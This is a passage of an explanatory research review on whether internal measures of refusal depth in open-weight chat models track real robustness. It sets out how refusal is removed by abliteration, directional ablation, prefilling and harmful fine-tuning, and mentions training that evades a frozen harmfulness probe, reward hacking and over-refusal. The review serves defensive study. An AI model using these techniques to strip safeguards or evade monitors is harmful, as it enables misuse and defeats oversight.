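# When internal measures of safety training become training targets: robustness or a fitted metric?

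## What are internal depth metrics, and what turns one into a training target?

Developers train chat models to refuse requests for harmful help, such as instructions for a weapon or a fraud. Many of these models, including Llama, Qwen and Gemma, have open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model, run it without supervision and alter it. Outsiders can often undo the refusals with little effort, so counting refusals on plain requests is a poor way to predict how the model will behave when someone tries to misuse it. Researchers have therefore looked for internal depth metrics, which are numbers that show how firmly refusal is embedded in a model. They compute these metrics from the model's activations (the intermediate values the network produces while reading a text), from its weights, or from its response to further training.

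Researchers first used these metrics to examine existing models. Several groups have since built defenses that train a model to score well on them. Such training may make the model harder to misuse, or it may only improve the score, and stronger tests have overturned some early claims of success.

### How training produces refusal

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to continue text and will often continue a dangerous request with an answer. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) tests how much safety training changes this by giving base models and their safety-trained versions the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful output for 68.6% of the instructions, and the safety-trained chat version for none.

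Two methods produce the change. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers written by people, including refusals. In preference training, commonly reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimization (DPO), the model learns to give more probability to answers that people rank above others. Both methods reward refusal, but neither specifies how the network should produce it, and Qi and colleagues found that training tends to settle on a simple solution. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases. When the researchers forced the base model to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", its harmful output fell from 68.6% to 2.1% without any safety training, because text that opens as a refusal usually continues as one. A model can therefore look safe when training has changed little beyond the first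 few tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The researchers attribute this to what the training rewards. People have no reason to write an example answer that starts to help and then refuses, and a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful openings that RLHF would penalize.

A little further training can largely remove this kind of refusal. When the same researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates and to 87.9% after six. Two models that refuse harmful requests equally often may differ a good deal in how much of this training they can withstand, and researchers look inside the models hoping to see that difference before an attacker finds it.

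### The residual stream and the refusal direction

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps a vector (a list of some thousands of numbers) for every token. Each layer computes an update from the vector and adds it back. Within a layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a small feed-forward network transforms the vector at its own position. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. Later layers receive what earlier layers computed about a request through the residual stream, so it is the obvious place to look for the cause of a refusal.

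Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked there in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the few template tokens that follow the instruction, just before the model begins its answer. For each layer $l$ and token position $i$ they then subtracted one average from the other:

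$$\mathbf{r}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}$ is the mean activation over the harmful instructions and $\boldsymbol{\nu}$ the mean over the harmless ones. Their difference gives one candidate vector for every layer and position. The selected candidate is the one that, on held-out prompts, best suppressed refusal when removed and best induced it when added, while disturbing the model's other behavior least. This vector, scaled to length one, is the refusal direction $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$.

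To remove the direction from an activation $\mathbf{x}$, one subtracts the part of $\mathbf{x}$ that points along it and leaves the rest alone:

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

Applying this operation, called directional ablation, at every layer and token made the models comply with most harmful requests. Adding the vector made models refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. Arditi and colleagues also showed that a permanent edit to the weights has the same effect as the ablation. Replacing every matrix $W$ that writes to the residual stream with $W - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}W$ prevents the model from writing along the refusal direction. This edit, known as abliteration, requires no further training and no examples of harmful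 answers.

Later work has complicated the first paper's idea of a single refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a direction for each of 11 categories of refusal and found them geometrically distinct, although steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. According to the literature review in *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of directions that can each mediate refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from a direction for refusal, so a model may still register a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal. A metric based on one estimated direction therefore depends on the prompts, layer and token position used to estimate it.

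### Attacks, judges and scores

Three attacks recur in this literature: abliteration, prefilling and harmful fine-tuning. Prefilling is the simplest. The attacker writes the first, compliant words of the model's answer and lets the model continue. This exploits a weakness that Qi and colleagues found in safety-trained models, whose share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50% as they were given more tokens of a harmful answer. Harmful fine-tuning, the most resource-intensive of the three, trains the released weights on pairs of harmful requests and answers. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Few Steps Further* that the defender acts once, before release, while the attacker then chooses the data, the learning rate and the length of training.

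Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the attacked model answers. A program normally judges what counts as an answer. The crudest judges count any reply without a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a success, while others use a classifier or a large language model. The rate also depends on how the attack was run. The abliterated Llama-2 7B of Arditi and colleagues answered 22.6% of harmful requests with its default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and 79.9% without it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tried up to 96 variants of abliteration and counted a request as answered if any variant succeeded. For one defended model this gave 73%, against 4% for a single variant drawn at random. Comparison with an undefended reference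 (the same model under the same attack, but without the defense) removes some of this arbitrariness.

The judge itself can mislead. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 for an attack that merely translated requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the full outputs mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their remedy is the StrongREJECT score, for which a language model grades each reply on three points:

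$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

StrongREJECT grades refusal as 0 or 1, and specificity and convincingness from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and a reply that complies scores the average of the other two grades, so a specificity of 0.5 and a convincingness of 0.75 give 0.625. Souly and colleagues compared judges with the median rating of five human labelers on 1,361 replies. Searching for refusal phrases overstated harm by 0.48, and StrongREJECT overstated it by 0.01. Part of the gap arose because attacks that get past a model's refusals also tend to make the model less competent.

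The same problem arises with defenses. A defended model that answers with gibberish or evasions will get a low harm score for the wrong reason, so Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, graded replies for coherence and directness as well as harm.

### Three families of metric

The first family of internal depth metrics measures how much a model still refuses harmful requests after researchers ablate its refusal direction or abliterate its weights. Researchers count the remaining refusals or, equivalently, score the harmfulness of the responses. The more often the model still refuses, the more its refusal seems to depend on something other than the removed direction.

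A second family measures distance or separability between representations, that is, how far the activations for one kind of text lie from those for another. Some defenses try to move a model's activations on harmful text away from where they lay before the defense; others concern how well activations tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. Brugere and colleagues give a definition of separability along the refusal direction. Project each activation onto $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ to obtain a single number. Let $m_U$ and $s_U^2$ be the mean and the variance of that number over a set $U$ of harmful prompts, and $m_S$ and $s_S^2$ the same quantities over a set $S$ of harmless ones. Separability is then

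$$d = \frac{(m_U - m_S)^2}{s_U^2 + s_S^2}$$

The numerator grows as the averages of the two sets move apart, and the denominator grows as each set spreads out, so a large $d$ means that the sets hardly overlap along that direction. Shrinking every activation by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged, so training can't lower $d$ that way. A high value shows that the model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, but researchers disagree on whether that is desirable. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found harmfulness increasingly separable in activations read at special tokens inserted deep into an answer, and treated this as evidence of a safety signal that a defense could use. Brugere and colleagues consider separability a liability because an attacker needs it to estimate the refusal direction, and their defense trains the model to reduce it. Neither interpretation involves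 checking what the model answers, whereas measuring refusal after ablation does.

The third family is harmfulness after a simulated fine-tuning attack. Starting from weights $\theta$, the developer runs some steps of harmful fine-tuning to obtain attacked weights $\theta'$ and then measures how harmful the model has become. Low harm at $\theta'$ means that this particular attack, with this number of steps, fails. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form of the defenses that train on such a measurement as

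$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{def}}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda R(\theta'), \qquad \theta' = \text{SimAttack}(\theta; \mathcal{D}_h)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{align}}$ is the ordinary loss for safe and useful behavior, $\mathcal{D}_h$ is a set of harmful examples, $R$ is a penalty on the attacked model and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a well-known defense of this type, $R$ is a tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still prefers a refusal to a harmful answer.

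Depth can also refer to token position in an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), for instance, measured how strongly training suppresses an unsafe response at each position up to the 128th token.

### From diagnosis to training target

Any of these metrics can be used in different roles, and refusal after ablation has now been used in all of them. Arditi and colleagues used it to diagnose models that had already been trained, so their measurements could not affect the training. Qwen 7B answered 7.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests when asked directly and 79.2% after abliteration, which suggested that ordinary safety training had left refusal easy to remove.

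Brugere and colleagues used a closely related measure to select models. For each of several defenses, they trained Qwen2.5-7B about a hundred times under different settings, and the search program Optuna proposed new settings based on earlier scores. The score averaged six quantities, including harm after affine concept editing, an attack that removes the refusal direction with an added offset. No gradient from this harm measure reached the weights, but it helped determine which models counted as the best.

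The effect shows in their figures for Representation Rerouting, a defense that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original position. With default settings, its harm score was 0.58 after affine concept editing and 0.80 after plain ablation. One of the three best models from the search scored 0.02 after affine concept editing but still scored 0.82 after plain ablation, which was not part of the search score. Harm also fell sharply under two other weight-editing attacks that the search score left out, so the search had found some real protection. The result comes from a single trained model, so it is unclear how typical it is. But the lack of improvement under plain ablation is what a fitted metric looks like, since such a metric improves without a matching gain against attacks outside the optimization.

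In abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), the defense that Kuo and colleagues propose, the measure enters the loss. At every training step the procedure estimates a refusal direction in each layer, finds the layer whose abliteration most raises the probability of harmful answers, and carries out that edit on a temporary copy of the weights $\tilde{\theta}$. The loss contains the term

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ar}} = -\log\left(\text{CE}(f_{\tilde{\theta}}(y^-), y^-) + \varepsilon\right)$$

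in which $y^-$ is a harmful answer, $\varepsilon$ is a small constant, and the cross-entropy CE is high when the edited model finds that answer improbable. Training lowers this loss by making harmful answers improbable even after the edit, while a second term preserves ordinary behavior. Strictly speaking the target is a stand-in for the metric, because a count of refusals provides no gradient to follow.

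Optimization pressure grows from diagnosis to selection to training on the metric. Diagnosis puts no pressure on the model under study. Selection can do no better than the best of the candidates that training happens to produce, whereas with a loss term the optimizer adjusts every trainable weight at each step to improve the metric. *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a 2025 post on the AI Alignment Forum, illustrates the difference with an invented case. In it, 10 of every 100 training ideas yield an aligned model, meaning one with the aims its developers intended, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If a developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, that model will be aligned half the time, since 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models out of the 100 would pass. If the developer instead puts the test into the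 loss, and a misaligned model needs only a slight change to pass, training will probably make that change, and the chance of alignment will stay near 10%.

The post acknowledges that real selection differs from random draws because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next, as Optuna does. A reply on the same forum, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, disputes the rule that one should never train on a test. It starts from Bayes' rule, by which the odds that a passing model is aligned equal the odds before the test multiplied by how many times likelier aligned models are to pass than misaligned ones. Training on the test usually lowers this multiplier, but it may also raise the odds before the test. With the figures above, training on the test would beat selection if it raised the share of aligned models from 10% to more than 50%, even if every model learned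 to pass and the test no longer provided any information.

The same ambiguity applies to robustness to misuse. ART may make refusal more robust in general, or it may only teach a model to withstand the edit that the training simulates. The refusal rate after that edit could be high in either case, so distinguishing the two requires an attack that the training did not simulate.

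## Why can a measure stop tracking robustness once it is optimized?

Optimizing a measure can make it lose its meaning, an effect usually called Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, came later. Neither version explains how the breakdown happens, and both suggest that it always does, which would count against every defense trained on an internal depth metric. Later work is more specific about how and when it happens.

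*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a regulator who cares about a goal but can observe only a proxy for it, and so keeps whatever scores above some threshold on the proxy. In safety training, the regulator is the developer, the goal is robustness to misuse, and the proxy is an internal depth metric. The paper distinguishes four ways the link between proxy and goal can fail.

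### Four ways the link breaks

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a developer trains fifty versions of a defense, measures how often each one still refuses after abliteration, and releases the one with the highest score. The measurement uses a limited set of prompts and an imperfect judge, so the winner's score probably reflects both real robustness and luck. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this variant unavoidable, because selecting on any inexact measure also selects for its errors.

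A metric can also track the goal well within the range where researchers observed it but badly outside that range, which is called extremal Goodhart. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds above its design limit. Distance between representations could fail in the same way. Among ordinary chat models, those that represent harmful and harmless text very differently may well refuse harmful requests more reliably. But training that pushes this distance far beyond its natural value gives the later layers activations unlike any they received before, and the relationship seen in ordinary models is no reason to expect a refusal in that case.

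In causal Goodhart, the developer's intervention breaks the link between the measure and robustness. For example, a teacher who raises students' grades does not change what they learned. Refusal after ablation can be manipulated in the same way, because it depends on an estimate of the refusal direction taken at particular layers and tokens. Training could alter the activations there so that the estimate has little to do with refusal. Ablating the estimated direction would then do almost nothing and the model would keep refusing, but an attacker who estimated the direction elsewhere could still remove the refusals.

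Adversarial Goodhart involves a second party with different aims. An attacker who reads that a defense trains against abliteration will try prefilling or fine-tune the weights instead.

Which of these failures can occur depends on how the developer uses the metric. Choosing among finished models can produce regressional and extremal effects, but causal effects require an intervention, such as adding the metric to the loss. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, treats these categories as candidate explanations that each need evidence of the mechanism, because a successful jailbreak does not by itself show which link failed. The survey also notes that stronger optimization can improve the target along with the proxy.

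### The gap between the metric and robustness

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, defined the gap for image classifiers, and the definition carries over to language models with small changes. A threat model specifies what an attacker may do, such as which prompts, weight edits and amounts of further training are allowed. Let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of all permitted attacks, and let $H(\theta, a)$ be the harm, from 0 to 1, that a model with weights $\theta$ does under attack $a$. Robustness concerns the worst case:

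$$L(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{A}} H(\theta, a)$$

Nobody can compute this maximum, because $\mathcal{A}$ contains every permitted prompt and every permitted fine-tuning run. The developer instead measures harm under a smaller set $\mathcal{S}$ of attacks that the training simulates:

$$\hat{L}(\theta) = \max_{a \in \mathcal{S}} H(\theta, a), \qquad \mathcal{S} \subset \mathcal{A}$$

The maximum over some attacks cannot exceed the maximum over all of them, so $\hat{L}$ never overstates the worst case and usually understates it. Uesato and colleagues call the difference $O = L - \hat{L}$ the model's obscurity to the attacks used. Training lowers $\hat{L}$, but nothing in the loss keeps $O$ from rising by the same amount, which would leave $L$ unchanged.

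A hypothetical model has harm scores of 0.8 under abliteration, 0.7 under prefilling and 0.9 under harmful fine-tuning. A defense that simulates only abliteration lowers the first score to 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged. The abliteration metric has improved, but the worst-case harm is still 0.9, so obscurity, the gap between the two, has grown from 0.1 to 0.8.

A high $\hat{L}$ is therefore conclusive because it shows that an attack works, while a low $\hat{L}$ may reflect either a strong defense or weak attacks. Representation distance and separability are even less informative because they don't measure harm. They set neither a lower nor an upper limit on $L$ unless someone separately shows how they relate to the model's answers.

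### How much of a high score is real?

The regressional variant has an exact answer in a simple case. Let $G$ be a model's true robustness and let the metric be $M = G + Z$, where $Z$ is independent noise with mean zero. If both are normally distributed, a formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the robustness to expect from a model that scores $m$:

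$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid M = m] = \mathbb{E}[G] + \left(m - \mathbb{E}[G]\right)\frac{\text{Var}(G)}{\text{Var}(G) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

If robustness and noise have equal variances, the fraction is one half. A defense chosen because its metric is two units above average should then be one unit more robust than average, since robustness and noise each account for half of the high score on average. If the noise had three times the variance of the robustness, the expected gain would be half a unit.

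Picking the highest score is still the right choice here, but the developer should expect less robustness than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of problems in the theory of agents, describes this variant as seemingly the easiest to beat, since Bayes' rule gives the correction. The correction is harder to make for a trained defense. A developer can estimate the luck in a measurement by repeating it with new prompts and new training runs, but the error from attacks missing from $\mathcal{S}$ appears in every repetition and looks like robustness.

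Noise of this kind also can't make a model worse as its score rises, yet Gao and colleagues observed that pattern. They worked with reward models, networks that score answers for how much people would like them. One large reward model stood in for human judgment, and smaller ones learned to imitate its preferences. The researchers then optimized a language model against an imitation, either by reinforcement learning or by generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest score. As the optimization went on, the true reward rose and then fell. When they kept the best of $n$ answers, it followed

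$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $d$ measures how far the optimized model has moved from the original, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. True reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve to data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then held up to 60,000. They attribute the decline mainly to extremal effects, and larger imitations, which are presumably more accurate, had a smaller $\beta$. Depth metrics are a different sort of proxy, so the curve itself may not transfer, but the experiment does show a score that leads the optimizer toward real improvement for a while and then away from it.

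*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether optimization ends in such a reversal depends on the tails of the error distribution, meaning how often the gap between measure and goal is very large. The paper calls the law weak when over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal and strong when it does harm. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis to errors that depend on the goal and adds a benign case. If goal and error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more, selecting for ever higher scores raises the expected goal without limit, even though the correlation between score and goal among the selected cases falls to zero. For defenses, this would mean that the high scorers are better as a group, but that their ranking within the group is a poor guide to which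 of them are best.

In Majka and El-Mhamdi's strong case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be large when the goal is small, and the expected goal falls toward its minimum as the score rises. Obscurity has a similar dependence. Since $\hat{L}$ can't go below zero, $O$ can't exceed $L$, so only a model that remains very vulnerable can have a large hidden gap. However, the theorems don't predict what happens here, because they concern scores that grow without bound and harm scores run from 0 to 1.

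### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers defending image classifiers ran into this gap years before anyone trained language models on depth metrics. An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find one using the gradient, which is how the classifier's loss changes with each pixel. They shift the pixels a little in the direction that raises the loss, then repeat. A defended classifier can resist this search because few such images exist, or because its gradient no longer leads to them.

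In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients, meaning that the defense's design left attackers without a useful gradient. The researchers' new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially, under the threat model set in each defense's own paper.

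Thermometer encoding is a case where training helped make measured robustness misleading. This defense turns each pixel value into a row of zeros and ones, which has no usable gradient. Its developers built an attack suited to the encoding, trained the classifier against it and reported 80% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. The same style of training without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had raised reported accuracy by about 30 points while making the classifier easier to attack. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training. The original evaluation had included a warning sign, because adversarial images made on a different network cut accuracy to 67%, and an attacker with full access to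 the classifier should never do worse than one without it.

Some defenses hid their gradients by design, but training can also produce this result unintentionally. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) studied classifiers trained on adversarial images made in a single gradient step, which takes less computation than a full search. The paper describes two solutions to this training objective. In one, no nearby image fools the classifier. In the other, the classifier's loss curves so sharply around each training image that the single-step attack produces images that are easy to classify. An ImageNet classifier trained this way appeared to have found the second solution, since it misclassified 26.6% of the single-step images made on itself but 36.3% of those made on an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues compare this to reward hacking, in which a system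 satisfies its formal objective in a way its designers did not intend.

Any defense that computes its simulated attack from the model it is training can succeed by making the model more robust to that attack or by making the attack weaker. For example, a procedure that estimates a refusal direction and removes it at every step can succeed because refusal no longer depends on any one direction, or because the estimate has become poor.

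Similar failures have since appeared in defenses for language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defenses with adaptive attacks tuned to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although the majority had originally reported rates near zero. Athalye and colleagues argue that a small increase in the attacker's effort doesn't make a defense more robust, since one that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. Larger increases could matter against casual misuse. The consistent way to credit them is to state the attacker's budget in the threat model, so that $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the attacks the budget allows.

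### When a proxy stays sound

Despite these failures, training against a simulated attack can produce real robustness if the simulation comes close to the worst case, because $\hat{L}$ is then nearly equal to $L$. Adversarial training, in which a classifier learns from adversarial images found by a thorough multi-step search, was one of the two defenses that Athalye and colleagues could not discredit. Its accuracy under attack stayed at 47%. Uesato and colleagues' stronger search barely changed that figure, but it cut the accuracy of another defense, a denoising filter, from 75% to zero.

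The gap between a metric and robustness also stays small when every permitted attack has to use whatever the metric measures. Brugere and colleagues' case for reducing separability is of this kind, because it concerns an attacker who has to estimate a refusal direction. Separability is a good metric against that attacker. But prefilling and harmful fine-tuning don't require estimating a direction, so separability covers only part of what someone with the weights can do.

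Third, it matters whether a measure tracks a cause or an effect of the desired behavior. Grades are an effect of learning, so changing them doesn't change learning, but improving a cause of the desired behavior should improve the behavior. Arditi and colleagues' experiments are evidence that the refusal direction is such a cause. However, a behavior that survives ablation may still need the ablated information. According to *Refit the Probe* (2026), ablating a single direction doesn't test necessity. The paper proposes refitting a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads activations, on the ablated activations to check whether the information is still there. After the researchers erased a whole subspace, no linear probe they fitted could read the information, and the models turned out to depend on it. Similarly, refusal that survives one ablation may rely on a neighboring direction that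 a more thorough attacker would also remove.

Developers can also re-estimate the metric as the model changes. Gao and colleagues calculated the benefit of periodically training a fresh reward model on new human feedback. By their fitted law for reinforcement learning, covering a distance $d$ in $k$ rounds rather than one would raise the final true reward by $\beta d \log k$, where $\beta$ is the constant for that method. Each doubling of the number of rounds therefore adds the same amount. The calculation assumes that the constants stay the same in every round, and the retraining does not reduce the regressional loss. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports a comparable benefit inside language models. Training shifted the model's representations in a way that evaded a frozen harmfulness probe. A probe that the researchers kept updating, or refitted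 from scratch, rotated by up to about 90 degrees and could still detect harmfulness.

This advice seems to clash with that of Tramèr and colleagues, who fixed their classifiers by training on adversarial images made on other, unchanging networks, so that the classifier in training could no longer weaken the attack. Such an image remains a legitimate attack however the classifier's weights change, but a direction estimated in an earlier version of a model may mean nothing in the current one. Defenses built on refusal directions therefore have to keep re-estimating them, and they avoid the degenerate solution only as long as the estimator is hard to fool.

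### Three outcomes for a trained defense

A harm score can fall after training because the model became more robust, because training fitted the metric, or because training damaged the model. Comparing three measurements with those of the undefended reference distinguishes these cases.

| Outcome | Harm under the simulated attack | Harm under other attacks | Ability on harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
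| Real gain | Falls | Falls | Roughly unchanged |
| Fitted metric | Falls | Roughly unchanged | Roughly unchanged |
| Damaged model | Falls | Often falls | Falls |

Actual defenses can mix these, as the Representation Rerouting model from Brugere and colleagues' search did: its improvement was partly real and partly fitted.

Damage to a model is easy to mistake for a real gain because it can lower harm under every attack at once. Ulurmak and Kurban therefore want reports on defenses to include benign utility and over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, alongside the harm figures. A harder case to classify would be a model that works normally until someone edits its weights, then loses its competence along with its refusals. That would be a real gain if the attacker couldn't repair the model, since the attack would yield nothing useful. If a little ordinary fine-tuning restores the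 lost ability, the defense has only added a step to the attack.

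## Does training against refusal-direction removal protect against other ways of removing refusal?

Abliteration takes little enough compute that a developer can simulate it repeatedly while fine-tuning a model to refuse, so refusal after ablation is a depth metric that is easy to turn into a training target. Since 2024, researchers have published several defenses that train against simulated ablation, and others that try to make the attacker estimate the wrong direction. The papers all report more refusal after standard ablation. The protection is smaller, and sometimes absent, against attackers who search for a better direction, re-estimate the direction, or use a method that doesn't depend on it.

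### Simulating ablation during training

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues first studied four kinds of jailbreak prompts, none of which change the model's weights. GCG appends an optimized string to the request, PAIR has a second language model repeatedly rewrite the request, AutoDAN evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and the fourth kind uses templates written by people. In three chat models, successful jailbreaks of all four kinds shifted the activations of harmful requests toward the harmless end of the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the activations along that direction to their value without the jailbreak, the attacks mostly stopped working. Ablating the direction therefore looked like a substitute for simulating each jailbreak separately that would take less computation.

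Their defense, refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), fine-tunes a model on harmful requests paired with refusals ($\mathcal{D}_r$) and harmless requests paired with helpful answers ($\mathcal{D}_u$). For a share $p$ of the harmful requests, it subtracts the refusal features $\mathbf{R}$ from the activations $\mathbf{H}$ while the model produces its answer:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\left[p\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H}-\mathbf{R}) + (1-p)\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H})\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_u}\left[\log f_\theta(y \mid x, \mathbf{H})\right]$$

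The first term rewards the model for refusing without its usual refusal signal, the second for refusing normally, and the third for staying helpful. Because fine-tuning changes the activations, Yu and colleagues recompute $\mathbf{R}$ every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts. The procedure needs about 1.5 times as many forward passes as ordinary fine-tuning.

ReFAT reduced the attack success rate under ablation from 53.3% to 10.4% on Llama-3-8B, from 85.6% to 21.1% on Mistral-7B and from 92.8% to 18.8% on Gemma-7B. Training on the same data without ablation left the rates at 50.8%, 70.0% and 44.2%, so the simulated attack accounted for nearly all of the gain on Llama-3-8B and most of it on Mistral-7B. ReFAT also helped against the four prompt attacks, which the training did not include, and this is evidence of a real gain rather than a fitted metric. On Mistral-7B, PAIR's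 success rate fell from 69.7% to 21.8% and GCG's from 63.5% to 16.6%.

The evidence has gaps, though. Yu and colleagues argue that ablation approximates the worst possible disturbance of the activations, but they support this by ranking the refusal feature against 99 random vectors. The activations have thousands of dimensions, so a deliberate search could still find a worse disturbance. The researchers also noticed that the GCG prompts that still worked often made the model respond in another language or in slang, which the harmless prompts used to estimate the direction did not cover. They did not test prefilling, harmful fine-tuning or an automated search over weight edits.

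Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, made the simulated attack less regular and added a second one. Their method, DeepRefusal, estimates a single refusal direction before training and never updates it. During fine-tuning it ablates that direction at random places, according to

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - Q_l M_{l,t}\,\hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{h}$$

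where $Q_l$ switches the ablation on for layer $l$ and $M_{l,t}$ switches it on for token $t$ in that layer. Each switch is on with probability 0.5, so about a quarter of the places lose the direction in any pass. The model can't tell in advance where its refusal signal will be missing. Some training examples also start the answer with 20 to 25 tokens of harmful text and then require a refusal, which simulates prefilling.

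On Llama-3-8B, this training cut the success rate of both simulated attacks to nearly zero, from 92.5% to 0.2% for ablation and from 86.8% to 0.4% for prefilling. Xie and colleagues also tested three other ways of constructing the refusal direction on that model, and none succeeded more than 1.3% of the time. The success rate of CodeAttack, which disguises the request as a programming task and had no counterpart in training, fell from 87.1% to 0.2%.

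The defense was less effective on the other models. On Llama-2-7B, Xie and colleagues found that ablating the original model's refusal direction, which training had removed, never succeeded as an attack. When they estimated a fresh direction on the defended model, the attack succeeded 36.9% of the time, compared with 90.4% before the defense. An evaluation that reused the training direction would therefore have made the defense look completely successful. On Mistral-7B, the researchers tested only the direction from a model with ordinary refusal training, and CodeAttack still worked 73.5% of the time, down from 86.5%.

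Unlike DeepRefusal, ReFAT recomputes the refusal direction during training. When Xie and colleagues changed only that component of DeepRefusal to match, the resulting Llama-3-8B complied with 75.8% of harmful requests after ablation. They found that the recomputed directions were unstable and often failed to control refusal, in which case the training was probably simulating a weak attack. Yu and colleagues had reported 10.4% for ReFAT on the same model. However, ablation succeeded against the undefended model 53.3% of the time in their test and 92.5% in Xie and colleagues' test, so ReFAT may have looked strong partly because the attack was weak. Xie and colleagues did not rerun ReFAT itself, so their result doesn't show how well it would resist their attack.

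The probability of ablating the refusal direction during training also matters. At 0.3 instead of 0.5, ablation attacks still broke DeepRefusal 73.5% of the time. At 0.7 they never succeeded, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 28.5% to 40.5%. Xie and colleagues found 0.5 to be a compromise on one model, and a similar setting may give a different trade-off on another.

Abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), from Kuo and colleagues, simulates an edit to the weights instead of a change to the activations. It computes the gradient at the abliterated copy of the weights described earlier and uses it to update the original weights. This treats the edit as fixed, so the gradient does not directly train the model to make the estimate of the refusal direction less accurate, although the estimate can still drift as the weights change.

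Kuo and colleagues tested abliteration, prefilling and the two combined on Gemma3-1B-IT, using harmful requests from the BeaverTails benchmark. ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 93% to 49%, of prefilling from 20% to 5% and of the combination from 96% to 67%. These rates are high partly because they are based on the best of many abliteration variants for each request. ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

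On the larger Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone reduced the success rate of abliteration, the attack it simulates, from 99% to 65%. It had no measurable effect on harmful fine-tuning, which succeeded 76.8% of the time with ART and 76.6% without it. Kuo and colleagues designed ART to be added to defenses against fine-tuning. When they combined it with TAR, one such defense, abliteration succeeded 67% of the time and harmful fine-tuning 43%.

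### Longer refusals

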